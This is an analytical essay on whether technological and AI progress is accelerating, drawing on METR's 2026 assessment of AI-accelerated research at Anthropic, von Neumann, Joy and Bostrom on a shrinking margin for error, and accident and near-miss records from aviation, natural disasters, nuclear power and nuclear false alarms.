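Jin, Ni and colleagues (2025) take a very different approach in *Will the Technological Singularity Come Soon?* and conclude that AI is about to slow down. They fitted a sum of three S-curves, one for each wave of AI research, to the cumulative number of famous AI systems from 1950 to 2023. The curves have ceilings of about 15, 63 and 1,665 systems and midpoints in 1957, 1993 and 2024. Jin and colleagues infer that the present wave grew fastest in about 2024 and will level off between 2035 and 2040 unless researchers make a new theoretical breakthrough.

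The count adds one for each famous system, whether it can barely write a sentence or can complete a week of programming. If a few companies released fewer but much better models, the curve would flatten even as capability rose faster than ever. The group's second dataset has the same weakness. It counts AI papers on a preprint server, so an S-curve there reflects how many people are publishing and how often, not how capable AI is.

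The statistical evidence for a ceiling is also weak. The data end in 2023, before the third S-curve's midpoint, and data from that early in an S-curve can hardly identify its ceiling. Jin and colleagues rejected a single exponential for the whole period, and the fit supports them. But a single exponential would also fit poorly if there were no ceiling and the growth rate rose when a new method arrived.

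They also tried a log-periodic power law, which researchers often use for growth that speeds up towards a critical date. On the group's main score for the total count, where lower is better, it got 168.9 and the three S-curves got 168.6, which favours the S-curves by odds of only about 1.2 to 1. The S-curves did fit the small counts of the 1950s and 1960s better, with a typical error of 3 percent instead of 15, but that hardly helps to predict the 2030s.

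### Faster inputs or AI doing research

If AI progress is accelerating, the reason may be that companies are buying more computing power, hiring more researchers or spending more on data, and not that AI is improving itself. In Bloom and colleagues' terms, research effort may have risen instead of research productivity. Progress driven by spending must slow when spending does, whereas AI that speeds up research might go on to produce still better research tools.

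The most detailed outside investigation is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff worked with Anthropic's internal data for eleven weeks and interviewed about fifteen people. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. On Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, growth since October 2025 was 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

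METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the current acceleration. It guesses that AI caused most of it, perhaps 80 percent. If the causes simply add up, AI contributed 0.72 of the extra 0.9, and without it Anthropic's pace would have been about 1.2 times the old one instead of 1.9 times. AI would then have made Anthropic's progress about 60 percent faster than it would otherwise have been, which is a large effect but well short of a doubling.

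The estimate of 1.9 depends heavily on how the analysis is done. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) notes that other reasonable methods gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Naam adds that Anthropic started behind the leaders and caught up, which would make its trend line steeper than the frontier's. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's further cautions that the index covers easily checked tasks and that progress during the comparison period may have been unusually slow.

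In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz concedes that the public models alone could show a single jump, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise an unchanged pace, but he argues that the unreleased internal models rule this out. Outsiders can't check this, because Anthropic used its right to redact the report to remove most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, in a reply reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but thought it was hard to say by how much. He also said that publishing the causes of the speed-up could help other companies go faster.

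Anthropic's estimates have risen. In August it said publicly that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares this with the private version of the same document, where the central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but it also considered a factor above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators. The technical document for Claude Haiku 5.5 later gave 1.7, and METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR also judged that Anthropic's July models had plausibly already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

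The strongest claims come from employees. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that users of Anthropic's best internal model thought it made them about 12 times as productive, twice the figure they had given a few months earlier. METR considers these informal polls very weak evidence. In May, METR (2026) criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its small sample, wording and coarse questions.

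Even if the employees were right about their own tasks, the company could still be moving only twice as fast. If AI speeds up 55 percent of the work 12-fold and leaves the rest unchanged, the work as a whole takes about half as long. Kwa, a METR researcher, similarly argues that faster coding can raise output only up to a limit when other work is a strict bottleneck. If coding took half of everybody's time, even instant coding would at most double the pace.

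OpenAI is more cautious about what its models contribute. Its researchers credited people with most of the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, although one researcher said an agent had suggested important ideas. In October, the median researcher there used $2,400 worth of agents a day at list prices, 62 percent more than in September. This use is hard to classify as either an input or AI-driven research, because every extra agent also needs computing power. Naam cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. METR's finding does not contradict this, because it rules out only faster growth in training compute, one of several inputs.

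### How strong the feedback is

Progress will keep accelerating only if each improvement in AI raises the pace again. If AI doubled the pace once and had no further effect, the index would rise in a steeper straight line, at 28 points a year instead of 14, and horizons would grow exponentially with a shorter but constant doubling time.

The form of the acceleration then depends on how much AI must improve to double the pace again. The next table starts from a pace of 28 points a year and uses invented figures for the improvement required.

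| Index points needed for each further doubling of the pace | Time each doubling takes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| No number is enough | – | Steady progress at 28 points a year |
| 28, then 56, then 112 | 8.3 months every time | Pace grows exponentially |
| 28 every time | 8.7 months, then 4.3, then 2.2 | Formula reaches infinity after 17 months |

The last two rows are almost identical during the first doubling. Anthropic has reported at most one doubling, so its data can't show which row is closest, even if METR's central estimate is right. METR saw no evidence of limits on algorithms, computing power or data that would stop further progress within 12 months, and it warns of a significant risk that the pace will rise again. But it changed its mind about possible bottlenecks several times during the investigation and is not confident in its conclusion about them.

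Human judgement may be one such bottleneck. METR's staff learned that AI speeds up Anthropic's research mainly by assisting people, though there are some signs that fully autonomous work will soon play a larger part. OpenAI's researchers still think they are better than the models at picking promising ideas, but one who works on training new models was not at all sure that this would last.

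## The argument that the margin for error shrinks

Von Neumann set out an early version of the argument in *Can We Survive Technology?*, which Fortune magazine published in June 1955, while he was a member of the US Atomic Energy Commission. He thought the industrial revolution had relied on a "safety factor", by which he meant room for industry to spread into new territory and for states to combine into larger political units. From the mid-eighteenth century to the early twentieth, this expansion absorbed the tensions that technology created. He believed that by the 1940s the room was running out.

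He argues that cheaper energy, better control and faster communication made large operations quicker, but human reaction times and habits still set most timescales. People therefore mainly used the extra speed to do more in the same time, over a wider area. A general staff might have needed two days to plan an attack in either 1850 or 1950, but the later attack could reach another continent. This kind of growth has to end once operations cover the whole earth.

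Von Neumann saw the effect first in war. During the First World War, people already said that the admiral of the British fleet could "lose the British Empire in one afternoon". He judged that by 1940 Russia was the only power in continental Europe that could survive a major defeat. He expected that nations would soon be as unstable in war as a country the size of Manhattan would have been against the weapons of 1900.

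He also wrote that the crisis did not come from accidents or human errors, so his subject was broader than the margin for error. But the same mechanism applies to mistakes. If people take as long as ever to notice a fault but its effects spread further in that time, the fault does more damage before they stop it.

His specific forecasts were less accurate. He thought energy might be free within a few decades, and that people would probably be intervening in the climate on a large scale by then. Neither happened. He was right that industry was beginning to affect the whole planet, and he already cited carbon dioxide from coal and oil as an example.

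### Why von Neumann thought bans would fail

Von Neumann rejected the obvious remedy of banning the most dangerous inventions. He argued that the branches of science and technology are so intertwined that suppressing one would eventually mean stopping them all. Governments had tried to keep military science separate from open science, but the separation lasted perhaps five years at a time, and a ban would have to last much longer. Anyone who broke the ban would also gain a military advantage, so it would need worldwide enforcement. If an authority capable of that existed, states would already have solved the conflicts that made the ban necessary. He also doubted that industrial societies would accept such restraint before the disasters they feared had happened.

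His alternative was "a long sequence of small, correct decisions". This is hard to achieve, because even if each decision has a 99 percent chance of being right, a sequence of 100 has only a 37 percent chance of containing no mistake. The advice can work only if society can survive most single mistakes.

Nuclear history supports him on secrecy but less so on control. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb four years after the United States, close to his estimate of how long secrets last. Yet in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom counted only nine nuclear-armed states 73 years after Hiroshima and said no non-state group was believed to have had a bomb. Bostrom partly credits treaties. Bombs also need plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which governments can guard more easily than an idea.

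Bill Joy, then chief scientist at the computer company Sun Microsystems, offered biological weapons as a more hopeful precedent in *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000). He noted that the United States gave them up unilaterally because it realised that they take enormous effort to create but are easy for others to copy. An international convention followed in 1972. The precedent is weaker than Joy suggests, because the Soviet Union signed the convention and then secretly ran a large weapons programme. Joy also acknowledged that controlling commercial technologies would require inspections on an unprecedented scale. Still, governments have limited some dangers for decades without shutting down whole sciences, contrary to what one would expect from von Neumann's argument.

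### Damage, correction time and recovery

A simple inequality makes it easier to see when the margin shrinks. It is an invented illustration, and none of the writers discussed here proposed it. Suppose a fault does D units of damage for every year it runs, its correction time is T years, and society can absorb at most S units. The mistake is survivable as long as

D × T < S.

The margin for error is then S/(D × T), and a margin of 1 means that no room is left.

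The next table shows how the margin changes if potential damage doubles every five years. It starts with D = 1, a correction time of one year and S = 16.

| Correction time | Now | 5 years | 10 years | 15 years | 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at one year | 16 | 8 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Halves every 5 years | 16 | 16 | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| Doubles every 10 years | 16 | 5.7 | 2 | 0.7 | 0.25 |

Potential damage follows the same exponential curve in all three rows. The margin runs out after 20 years if the correction time stays fixed, and after about 13 if it lengthens. If the correction time halves each time the damage doubles, the margin never changes, but by year 20 people have to notice and stop the fault in about three weeks instead of a year.

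S is constant in the table, although a richer society can usually absorb more. World output growing at 3 percent a year doubles about every 23 years. If S grew at the same rate, the margin in the first row would last about 25 years instead of 20. The margin shrinks whenever the growth rates of D and T add up to more than the growth rate of S.

Nobody has measured these three quantities on a common scale, so the formula can't show whether the real margin is shrinking. It also assumes that damage builds up steadily, but a bomb does most of its damage before anyone can react, and something that copies itself does most of its damage late.

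### Self-replication and falling skill requirements

Joy was mainly worried about things that copy themselves. A bomb explodes once, he argued, but an engineered organism, a tiny machine or a robot that can copy itself may quickly get out of control. He began to take the danger seriously in 1998, after meeting Kurzweil and reading part of his forthcoming book.

Correcting a fault quickly matters far more when the fault can replicate. If a harmful organism doubles in number every day, one becomes about 1,000 in ten days and about a million in twenty, so stopping it on day 10 instead of day 20 prevents 99.9 percent of the spread. If a fault did damage at a steady rate, stopping it on day 10 instead of day 20 would prevent only half the damage.

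Joy also thought these technologies would let individuals and small groups cause mass destruction. Nuclear weapons required rare materials and protected information, and biological and chemical weapons programmes tended to need large facilities. He expected future weapons to require only knowledge, which people can copy freely. He expected companies to develop the underlying technologies for profit, which would make dangerous work harder to separate from useful work.

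Some of his fears were premature. In 2000 he thought the breakthrough behind molecular assemblers, machines that build objects from individual molecules, was quite likely within 20 years, but it did not arrive. He also claimed, too sweepingly, that defences against self-replicating technologies would be at least as dangerous as the technologies themselves. He had in mind a proposed artificial immune system for the whole biosphere, which might attack the life it was meant to protect, but vaccines also defend against things that replicate, and with far smaller risks.

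The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky turned the idea of falling requirements into a rule. Futurist Speaker's *Is Moore’s Law for Mad Science Inevitable?* quotes him as saying that the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world drops by one point every 18 months. He probably meant this partly as a joke, and there are no data behind the number, but it has an interesting consequence. IQ scores roughly follow a bell curve with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, so in a world of 8 billion people, a steady fall in the threshold would have these effects:

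| Minimum IQ | Years from the start | People above the threshold | Both able and willing, if one in 100 million is willing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 160 | 0 | 250,000 | 0.0025 |
| 145 | 22.5 | 11 million | 0.1 |
| 130 | 45 | 180 million | 1.8 |

The threshold falls at a constant rate, yet the number of people who meet it rises more than 700-fold in 45 years. The danger could therefore increase very quickly even if the technology that lowers the threshold does not accelerate.

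But IQ is a poor measure of what such a person would need. A commenter on Schneier on Security (2015) thought he could probably learn from the internet how to build a nuclear bomb but would not be able to get the materials. If materials or equipment are the bottleneck, lowering the skill required makes few more people capable. Joy argues that for some future technologies this bottleneck will disappear.

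### Bostrom's vulnerable world

The philosopher Nick Bostrom asks whether there is an undiscovered technology that would by default destroy the civilisation that invents it. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey, meaning moderately harmful or mixed. A black ball would be the civilisation-destroying technology. People can't put a ball back, because they can't un-invent a technology.

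Nick Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis states that if technological development continues, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world sufficiently leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states can't reliably stop individuals or small groups from carrying out illegal acts, no institution can reliably solve global problems of cooperation, and people have a wide range of motives, with a few willing to destroy civilisation even if they would suffer greatly themselves. Bostrom considers it an open question whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

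He describes four ways in which the world could be vulnerable.

| Source of the danger | Bostrom's example |
|---|---|
| Individuals or small groups can easily cause mass destruction | Anyone can make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery |
| Powerful actors have strong incentives to cause it | Whichever nuclear power strikes first escapes retaliation |
| Many people each do a little harm | The climate warms by 15 or 20°C instead of 3°C |
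| A technology carries a hidden risk | A physics experiment converts the earth into strange matter |

Only the last of these is a mistake in the ordinary sense. In the other cases the harm comes from malice or from people following their own interests, so more careful engineering would not prevent it. Bostrom therefore looks to much stronger policing and global governance, which carry their own dangers. He agrees with von Neumann that giving up technology in general is unrealistic, and adds that a complete and permanent halt to invention would itself be an existential catastrophe.

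A world that is vulnerable in Bostrom's sense may still have some margin for error, because humanity might recover from the devastation he describes. He counts an event as devastation if it kills at least 15 percent of the world's population or cuts global output by more than half for over a decade.

His argument also allows for a period of vulnerability to end when people develop an affordable defence. *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, by the scientist Michael Nielsen (2024), makes a similar point about what he calls recipes for ruin. These are cheap, simple instructions that would let a small group with typical education and resources do catastrophic damage to humanity. Whether a set of instructions is such a recipe depends partly on existing defences. For example, a pathogen could devastate one population and hardly affect another that is already immune. The order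 of inventions matters too, since a missile shield built before many countries have long-range missiles has different effects from one built afterwards.

Michael Nielsen thinks people will probably discover recipes for ruin, though he doesn't argue for this in detail. He suspects that people's views on this depend largely on their training, with physicists and chemists more impressed than economists by the hidden potential of the physical world. Some recipes might be nearly impossible to defend against, whatever the order of discovery, and the growth of protective technology would not help with those.

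### Less time to notice and respond

Much of the case for a shrinking margin depends on how much time people have to correct mistakes. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the events of the past century happening ten times as fast. The Cuban Missile Crisis would have lasted 31 hours instead of 13 days, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that a decision made within 24 hours would probably have been quite different and much riskier.

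His testimony is good evidence that time to think can improve a decision. But faster research would not necessarily shorten every crisis, because the pace of a naval blockade depends on ships and messages, not on the rate of scientific discovery. Faster research is more worrying for slow processes such as writing treaties or learning from experience. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that institutions which learn by trial and error over a human lifetime would be too slow if a century of technology arrived in a decade. They accept that AI advisers might help, but not that humans would stop being the bottleneck.

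Harmful technologies can be slow to correct even when technology develops at a normal pace. David Collingridge explained one reason in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can change it easily but don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, industries and habits have grown up around the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. Leaded petrol, for example, went on sale in the United States in 1923, and Algeria, the last country to sell it for cars, stopped only in 2021. Acceleration can make this dilemma worse. If a product reaches a billion users in two years instead of twenty, it may become entrenched before researchers finish the first long-term study of its effects.

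Collingridge recommended choosing technologies that people can still change or abandon later. This keeps T in the inequality short without requiring anyone to predict D. The recommendation is hardest to follow when the least reversible option is also the most profitable.

Law adds a further delay. Legal scholars speak of a "pacing problem" when technology changes faster than the rules that govern it. The problem can get worse even if the delay stays the same. Suppose a legislature always takes five years to pass a law. A technology whose power doubles every five years will be twice as powerful when the law passes as when work on it began, while one whose power doubles every year will be 32 times as powerful.

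But many harms need no new law, because rules on negligence, fraud and murder apply to a new machine from the day it goes on sale. The legal scholar Lyria Bennett Moses has argued that people who say law is falling behind lump together several problems, such as uncertainty about how an old rule applies and rules that have lost their purpose. Courts can often settle how an old rule applies without the legislature. Lawmakers can also prepare for change in a predictable direction by writing a rule that takes effect when a technology reaches a certain level. Surprises are harder to plan for, and a single one can cause trouble even when technology is generally changing slowly.

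### Whether acceleration causes the shrinkage

Bostrom's example of an easy nuclear bomb shows that the margin for error can disappear even if progress isn't accelerating. Technology could have stood almost still for a century before somebody discovered that glass, metal and a battery were enough to destroy a city. D would then jump in a single step, and nobody could have predicted the jump from the earlier growth rate. Slower progress would have delayed the discovery without making it less dangerous.

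Faster technological progress can also preserve or widen the margin for error by improving protection. In 2020, companies took about eleven months to go from the genetic sequence of the COVID-19 virus to an authorised vaccine. The previous record, for the mumps vaccine, was about four years. Science had become much faster at producing vaccines, although some of the same knowledge could help somebody design a worse virus.

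Eleven months was extraordinarily fast for a vaccine, but the virus had already spread around the world. Even when correction time has fallen, it can still be too long for a disease that kills faster. If vaccine developers become four times as fast but the time available shrinks tenfold, they still lose ground.

Wealth may protect society less from global disasters than from local ones. A country can recover from an earthquake partly because unaffected regions can send food, doctors and money. When a disaster strikes everywhere, there are no unaffected regions to send help. This was von Neumann's point about room, and it suggests that S grows more slowly than world output for the largest disasters. Stockpiles and spare capacity could raise S, but market competition often encourages firms to cut both.

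The inference from acceleration to a shrinking margin therefore depends on premise 5 of the argument in the first section, that the worst mistake outgrows the ability to deal with it. A growth curve for technology can't establish that premise. Acceleration does make it more plausible where correction depends on human beings, who can't double their speed every few years. Michael Nielsen has a similar concern. He observes that people have so far dealt surprisingly well with the problems created by science, and without the prospect of superintelligent AI he would probably leave the remaining ones to future generations. But he worries that AI may create such problems faster, as well as being a danger itself.

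### Trial and error when the first error may be final

The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky defended trial and error as a source of safety in *Searching for Safety* (1988). He argued that nobody can foresee every harm, so a society that demands proof of safety before it tries anything will try very little and miss improvements that would have made it safer, such as a drug whose benefits far outweigh its side effects. Small trials in many places reveal problems while they are still small, and the trials also produce knowledge and wealth that help people deal with unexpected dangers.

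Wildavsky accepted that prevention makes sense for dangers people understand well. He objected to spending heavily to guard against dangers people have only guessed at, because most of those guesses will turn out to be wrong, and money spent on an imaginary danger can't help with a real one. Von Neumann's warning that most first guesses about the effects of technology are wrong supports this objection.

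The physicist Max Tegmark thinks that learning from mistakes is no longer a safe way to manage the most powerful technologies. In an essay for New Hampshire Public Radio (2017), he describes a race between the growing power of technology and the wisdom with which people manage it. People invented the fire extinguisher after making mistakes with fire, and the seat belt after making mistakes with cars. With nuclear weapons or superintelligent AI, he argues, even one mistake is unacceptable. He told IEEE Spectrum that people need to get such technologies right the first time.

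This claim is too strong if it covers every mistake. Accidents with nuclear weapons have not started a nuclear war, and some led to better safeguards. Trial and error fails only when the first serious error is also unrecoverable. Even for a technology that could cause such an error, engineers can often test components separately, run the whole system at a small scale or keep it isolated. These precautions work less well when the danger appears only at full scale.

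The first nuclear test, in July 1945, was a trial of this kind. The physicist Edward Teller had worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. No smaller explosion of the same type could have settled the question safely, so the scientists had to rely on calculation. Joy reports that a revised estimate put the chance of destroying the world at three in a million.

Such an estimate is only as reliable as the reasoning behind it. Suppose there is one chance in a thousand that the calculation contains a serious flaw, and one chance in ten of disaster if it does. That possibility alone adds a risk of 100 in a million, more than thirty times the calculated figure. Getting a dangerous technology right the first time therefore requires people to judge how reliable their own analysis is, usually without an experiment to check it.

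In 1954 American scientists made a serious mistake in a similar calculation. They predicted that the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb test would yield 6 megatons, with a range of 4 to 8, but it yielded 15. They had assumed that only one of the two forms of lithium in the bomb would contribute to the reaction, but the other contributed more. Fallout poisoned people on nearby islands and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. The scientists could learn from the error because it was survivable, and Bostrom considers it lucky that they made it in this calculation and not in the one about the atmosphere.

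## What accidents and near misses show

Most safety records show how often accidents happen, but the margin for error depends on how bad the worst accidents are and how long correction takes. Frequency, severity and correction time each need separate evidence.

### Flying and natural disasters

Airlines have one of the longest records of falling risk. Arnold Barnett of MIT and Jan Reig Torra estimated the chance that a passenger boarding a commercial flight anywhere in the world would die on it. The next table gives their figures, from MIT News' *Study*.

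| Period | Risk of death per boarding |
|---|---|
| 1968–1977 | 1 in 350,000 |
| 1978–1987 | 1 in 750,000 |
| 1988–1997 | 1 in 1.3 million |
| 1998–2007 | 1 in 2.7 million |
| 2008–2017 | 1 in 7.9 million |
| 2018–2022 | 1 in 13.7 million |

The risk per boarding has fallen about 7 percent a year, halving roughly every decade. This decline has more than offset the growth in traffic. Airbus' *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents* (2026) reports 8.3 million jet flights in 1975 and 35.2 million in 2025, a fourfold rise. The risk per boarding fell 39-fold between the first and last periods in the table.

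ICAO, the United Nations' aviation agency, counted four fatal accidents in 2025, down from ten in 2024, but deaths rose from 296 to 387 because a single crash killed 260 people. The 2025 death rate was 78 per billion passengers, or about one in 13 million, close to Barnett's figure for 2018 to 2022.

The number of fatal accidents also depends on who is counting. The airlines' trade association, IATA (2026), counted eight for 2025, while Airbus counted three. Airbus covers only larger jets, and it left out the year's deadliest crash, Air India 171, because investigators had not yet established the cause. The count also varies a lot from year to year. IATA's *Safety Report* (2026) lists one fatal accident in 2023 and seven in 2024. The improvement is clearer over longer periods, with the rate falling from one fatal accident per 3.5 million flights in 2012–2016 to one per 5.6 million in 2021–2025.

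The deadliest airline accident is still the 1977 collision of two jumbo jets on Tenerife, which killed 583 people. An aircraft carries a limited number of passengers, so a society can easily survive any crash. Aviation's safety record therefore supports Wildavsky's case for trial and error when society can survive each error, but it isn't evidence about technologies where a single error could be too large to survive.

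Correction can be slow even in aviation. The Boeing 737 MAX entered service in May 2017 with software that could push the nose down because of one faulty sensor. A crash in October 2018 killed 189 people, but regulators grounded the aircraft only after a second crash killed 157 in March 2019, so it flew with the fault for 22 months. The industry can also learn from accidents late or not at all. IATA found that only 63 percent of reports on accidents from 2019 to 2023 met the investigating countries' treaty obligations.

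Deaths from natural disasters are some evidence of how well society can absorb damage. Gresser's *Natural disaster death rates fell by over 90% in the last century* (2023) gives averages of 524,000 deaths a year in the 1920s, 99,000 in the 1970s and 13,000 in the 2020s. The world's population meanwhile grew from 2 to 8 billion, so deaths per million people fell from 262 to fewer than 2. Our World in Data's *Natural Disasters* attributes the decline to better forecasts, warnings, buildings and food supplies rather than weaker hazards. The early records miss many smaller disasters, so the true decline may be larger.

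But the average for the 2020s covers only a few years and is probably too low. CRED's *Disaster Year In Review 2024* (2025) counts 16,753 deaths in 2024, and EM-DAT's *Earth, Wind & Fire* (2026) counts 16,607 in 2025. The annual average for 2005 to 2024 was 57,429, more than three times as many, because a few catastrophes dominate it.

One event can create an apparent trend. SpaceDaily reports that storms killed 36,652 people in 2015–2025, 80 percent fewer than the 184,237 killed in the preceding decade. But Cyclone Nargis alone killed about 140,000 people in Myanmar in 2008. Without it, the decline would be only about 17 percent.

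These totals also miss most deaths from heat, which official records usually attribute to heart disease or a similar cause. The Lancet Countdown, a research project on climate and health, estimates that heat killed 546,000 people a year between 2012 and 2021, 63 percent more than in the 1990s. That is over thirty times the number of disaster deaths EM-DAT recorded for 2025. The two counts use different methods, and a larger and older population explains part of the rise, but the estimate suggests that disaster deaths have fallen less than the totals indicate.

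### Why a good average says little about the worst case

Suppose accidents at factory A kill ten people every year. Accidents at factory B kill only one person a year, but B also has a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of an explosion that would kill 100,000. On average, B kills 101 people a year, about ten times as many as A. But B has a 95 percent chance of going 50 years without an explosion, and its record would then show one-tenth as many deaths as A's.

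Fifty years without an explosion would not prove that explosions are very rare. If the chance were 6 percent a year, B would still have almost a 5 percent chance of avoiding one for that long. To learn about the worst case, people need either a much longer record or a way to infer the risk of large accidents from smaller ones.

### Nuclear-energy accidents

*Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette, 2015) tries to make that inference for nuclear energy. It covers 174 accidents from 1946 to 2014, at power stations and elsewhere in the fuel cycle, that killed somebody or did at least $50,000 of damage. A later summary, *Reassessing the safety of nuclear power* (Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette, 2016), covers 216 events. Because small accidents often go unreported, the main analysis uses only those that cost at least $20 million in 2013 dollars.

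The number of these accidents per reactor fell from the 1970s onwards, dropped sharply after Chernobyl in 1986 and then levelled off at about 0.003 a year. With 388 reactors running, that means just over one accident a year worldwide.

Severity followed a different course. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the median cost fell from $283 million to $77 million, but a few later accidents were enormously expensive. For accidents since 1980, the group fitted a Pareto distribution, a formula that allows for extremely large events:

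chance that an accident costs more than x = (20/x)^0.55,

where x is in millions of dollars and is at least 20. Each tenfold increase in cost makes an accident only about 3.5 times rarer. By this formula, about 28 percent of these accidents cost more than $200 million and 0.6 percent cost more than $200 billion.

When the exponent is below 1, the formula has no finite average, so the expected cost depends on the assumed maximum cost of an accident, which can't be determined from past accidents. If nothing can cost more than the 2011 Fukushima disaster, which the group put at $166 billion, the expected cost is about $1.5 billion a year. If the limit is ten times higher, the expected cost rises to about $5.5 billion a year.

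*Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette, 2017) estimates a 50 percent chance of an accident at least as costly as Fukushima every 60 to 150 years. The preprint's estimate was 50 years. Neither forecast accounts for safety improvements made after Fukushima.

Cost is a questionable measure of severity. It includes evacuation, lost production, fines and court claims, so it partly reflects how a government responds and how rich the country is. Deaths hardly affect it. The group values each life at $6 million, so the 573 deaths it attributes to the Fukushima evacuation add about $3.4 billion, or 2 percent of the total. The group acknowledges that the method is "imperfect and full of controversies". The cost measure also leaves out the harm from burning fossil fuels when reactors close.

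A revised estimate for one accident can also change the results a lot. In the preprint, Chernobyl's estimated cost was roughly $30 billion, and Fukushima made up about 60 percent of all damage. In the published version, Chernobyl and Fukushima together cost nearly five times as much as the other 173 accidents combined. If the other estimates stayed about the same, Chernobyl's must have risen to more than $200 billion.

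The group also compared accidents by the radiation they released, which avoids the problems of measuring them in money. Four of them, at Chernobyl, Fukushima, Three Mile Island and Kyshtym in the Soviet Union, released far more than the pattern of smaller accidents would suggest. The group calls such outliers "dragon kings" and suspects that accidents can run out of control once they pass a certain size. This evidence comes from only 15 events. *Multiple Outlier Detection in Samples with Exponential & Pareto Tails* (2015) reaches the same conclusion but notes that its tests lose power when they use only the 20 largest losses.

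Wheatley and colleagues summarise the trend as fewer accidents but more severe ones. The fall in frequency is well supported, but the rise in severity is less certain. Under the formula for recent accidents, about 1.8 percent would cost more than $30 billion. None of the 44 accidents in the data from before 1980 cost that much, but if the same formula had applied then, there would still have been a 45 percent chance of seeing none. Extreme accidents may always have been possible, and there may have been too few accidents before 1980 for one to occur.

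### Three nuclear false alarms

Near misses provide information that accident records don't contain. An intercontinental missile takes about half an hour to arrive, and a submarine-launched missile can take much less, so leaders would have only minutes to decide whether a warning was real.

| Date | False warning | Cause | What stopped it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 November 1979 | A large Soviet missile attack | Training data entered the live American warning system | Satellites and radars showed no launches, and the alert ended after about six minutes |
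| 3 June 1980 | Changing numbers of Soviet missiles | A 46-cent computer chip failed | Displays at different command posts disagreed, and sensors showed no attack |
| 26 September 1983 | Five American missiles | Sunlight on high clouds triggered a Soviet satellite system | The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged the warning false after about five minutes |

In 1979, fighters took off in response to a false warning, as did the American president's emergency command aircraft, without him on board. In 1980, bomber crews started their engines in response to another. Robert Gates, who later became CIA director, writes in *From the Shadows* (1996) that President Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, was a minute away from phoning the president when he learned that one warning was false. Carter would have had three to seven minutes to decide on retaliation. Accounts differ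 on whether this happened in 1979 or 1980, but Brzezinski was called at 3 a.m., which fits the 1980 alarm better.

Experts broadly agree on the technical causes but not on how close the world came to war. In a 1980 Senate report, Gary Hart and Barry Goldwater counted 151 false alarms in 18 months, four of which raised the alert level of bomber or missile crews. They concluded that the system as a whole had worked because people recognised the faulty data. The political scientist Scott Sagan was less reassured, arguing in *The Limits of Safety* (1993) that adding backup systems can create new ways for things to go wrong, and that military organisations often fail to learn from their mistakes.

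People disagree more about the 1983 alarm. Bruce Blair, a nuclear command specialist and former American missile officer, called it the closest the United States had come to accidental nuclear war. Russia's mission to the United Nations said in 2006 that one person could not have started or prevented a war, because a decision to retaliate required confirmation from several systems. Petrov himself gave weight to the lack of confirmation from ground radar. If he had passed the warning on as genuine, his superiors might have noticed this too, but they would have had less time.

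The three alarms show that serious faults occurred on both sides and that independent checks caught them. It is unclear whether such faults have become more or less common since, because governments have released much less information about recent alarms. A low number of known near misses could be due to better equipment or greater secrecy.

### What survivors can't record

Survival is weaker evidence of safety than it may seem. If each of the three alarms had a 1 percent chance of ending in nuclear war, the world had a 97 percent chance of getting through all of them. If each had a 10 percent chance, the world still had a 73 percent chance. Getting through all three was therefore only about 1.3 times as likely at the lower risk as at the higher one. The 81 years since 1945 without a nuclear war between states are also weaker evidence than they may seem. Even at a risk of 3.6 percent a year,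 there would be about a 5 percent chance of going that long without one.

No historian can find a disaster in humanity's past that killed everyone, however likely such disasters were, because nobody would have been left to look. Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom argued in *Anthropic Shadow* (2010) that this leads people to underestimate the risk. The philosopher Teruji Thomas disputes this in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024), arguing that survival still counts as ordinary evidence that the risk was low. Even if Thomas is right, the arithmetic above shows that surviving a few alarms is not much evidence of low risk.

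An error can be unrecoverable without killing everyone. Survivors of a permanent collapse could still write about what went wrong, so survivorship bias applies fully only to errors that leave no one to record them. But people in a society that hasn't collapsed will, by definition, find only recoverable errors in its past, so they can't treat the absence of unrecoverable ones as proof that the margin for error is wide.

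### Faults that spread faster than repairs

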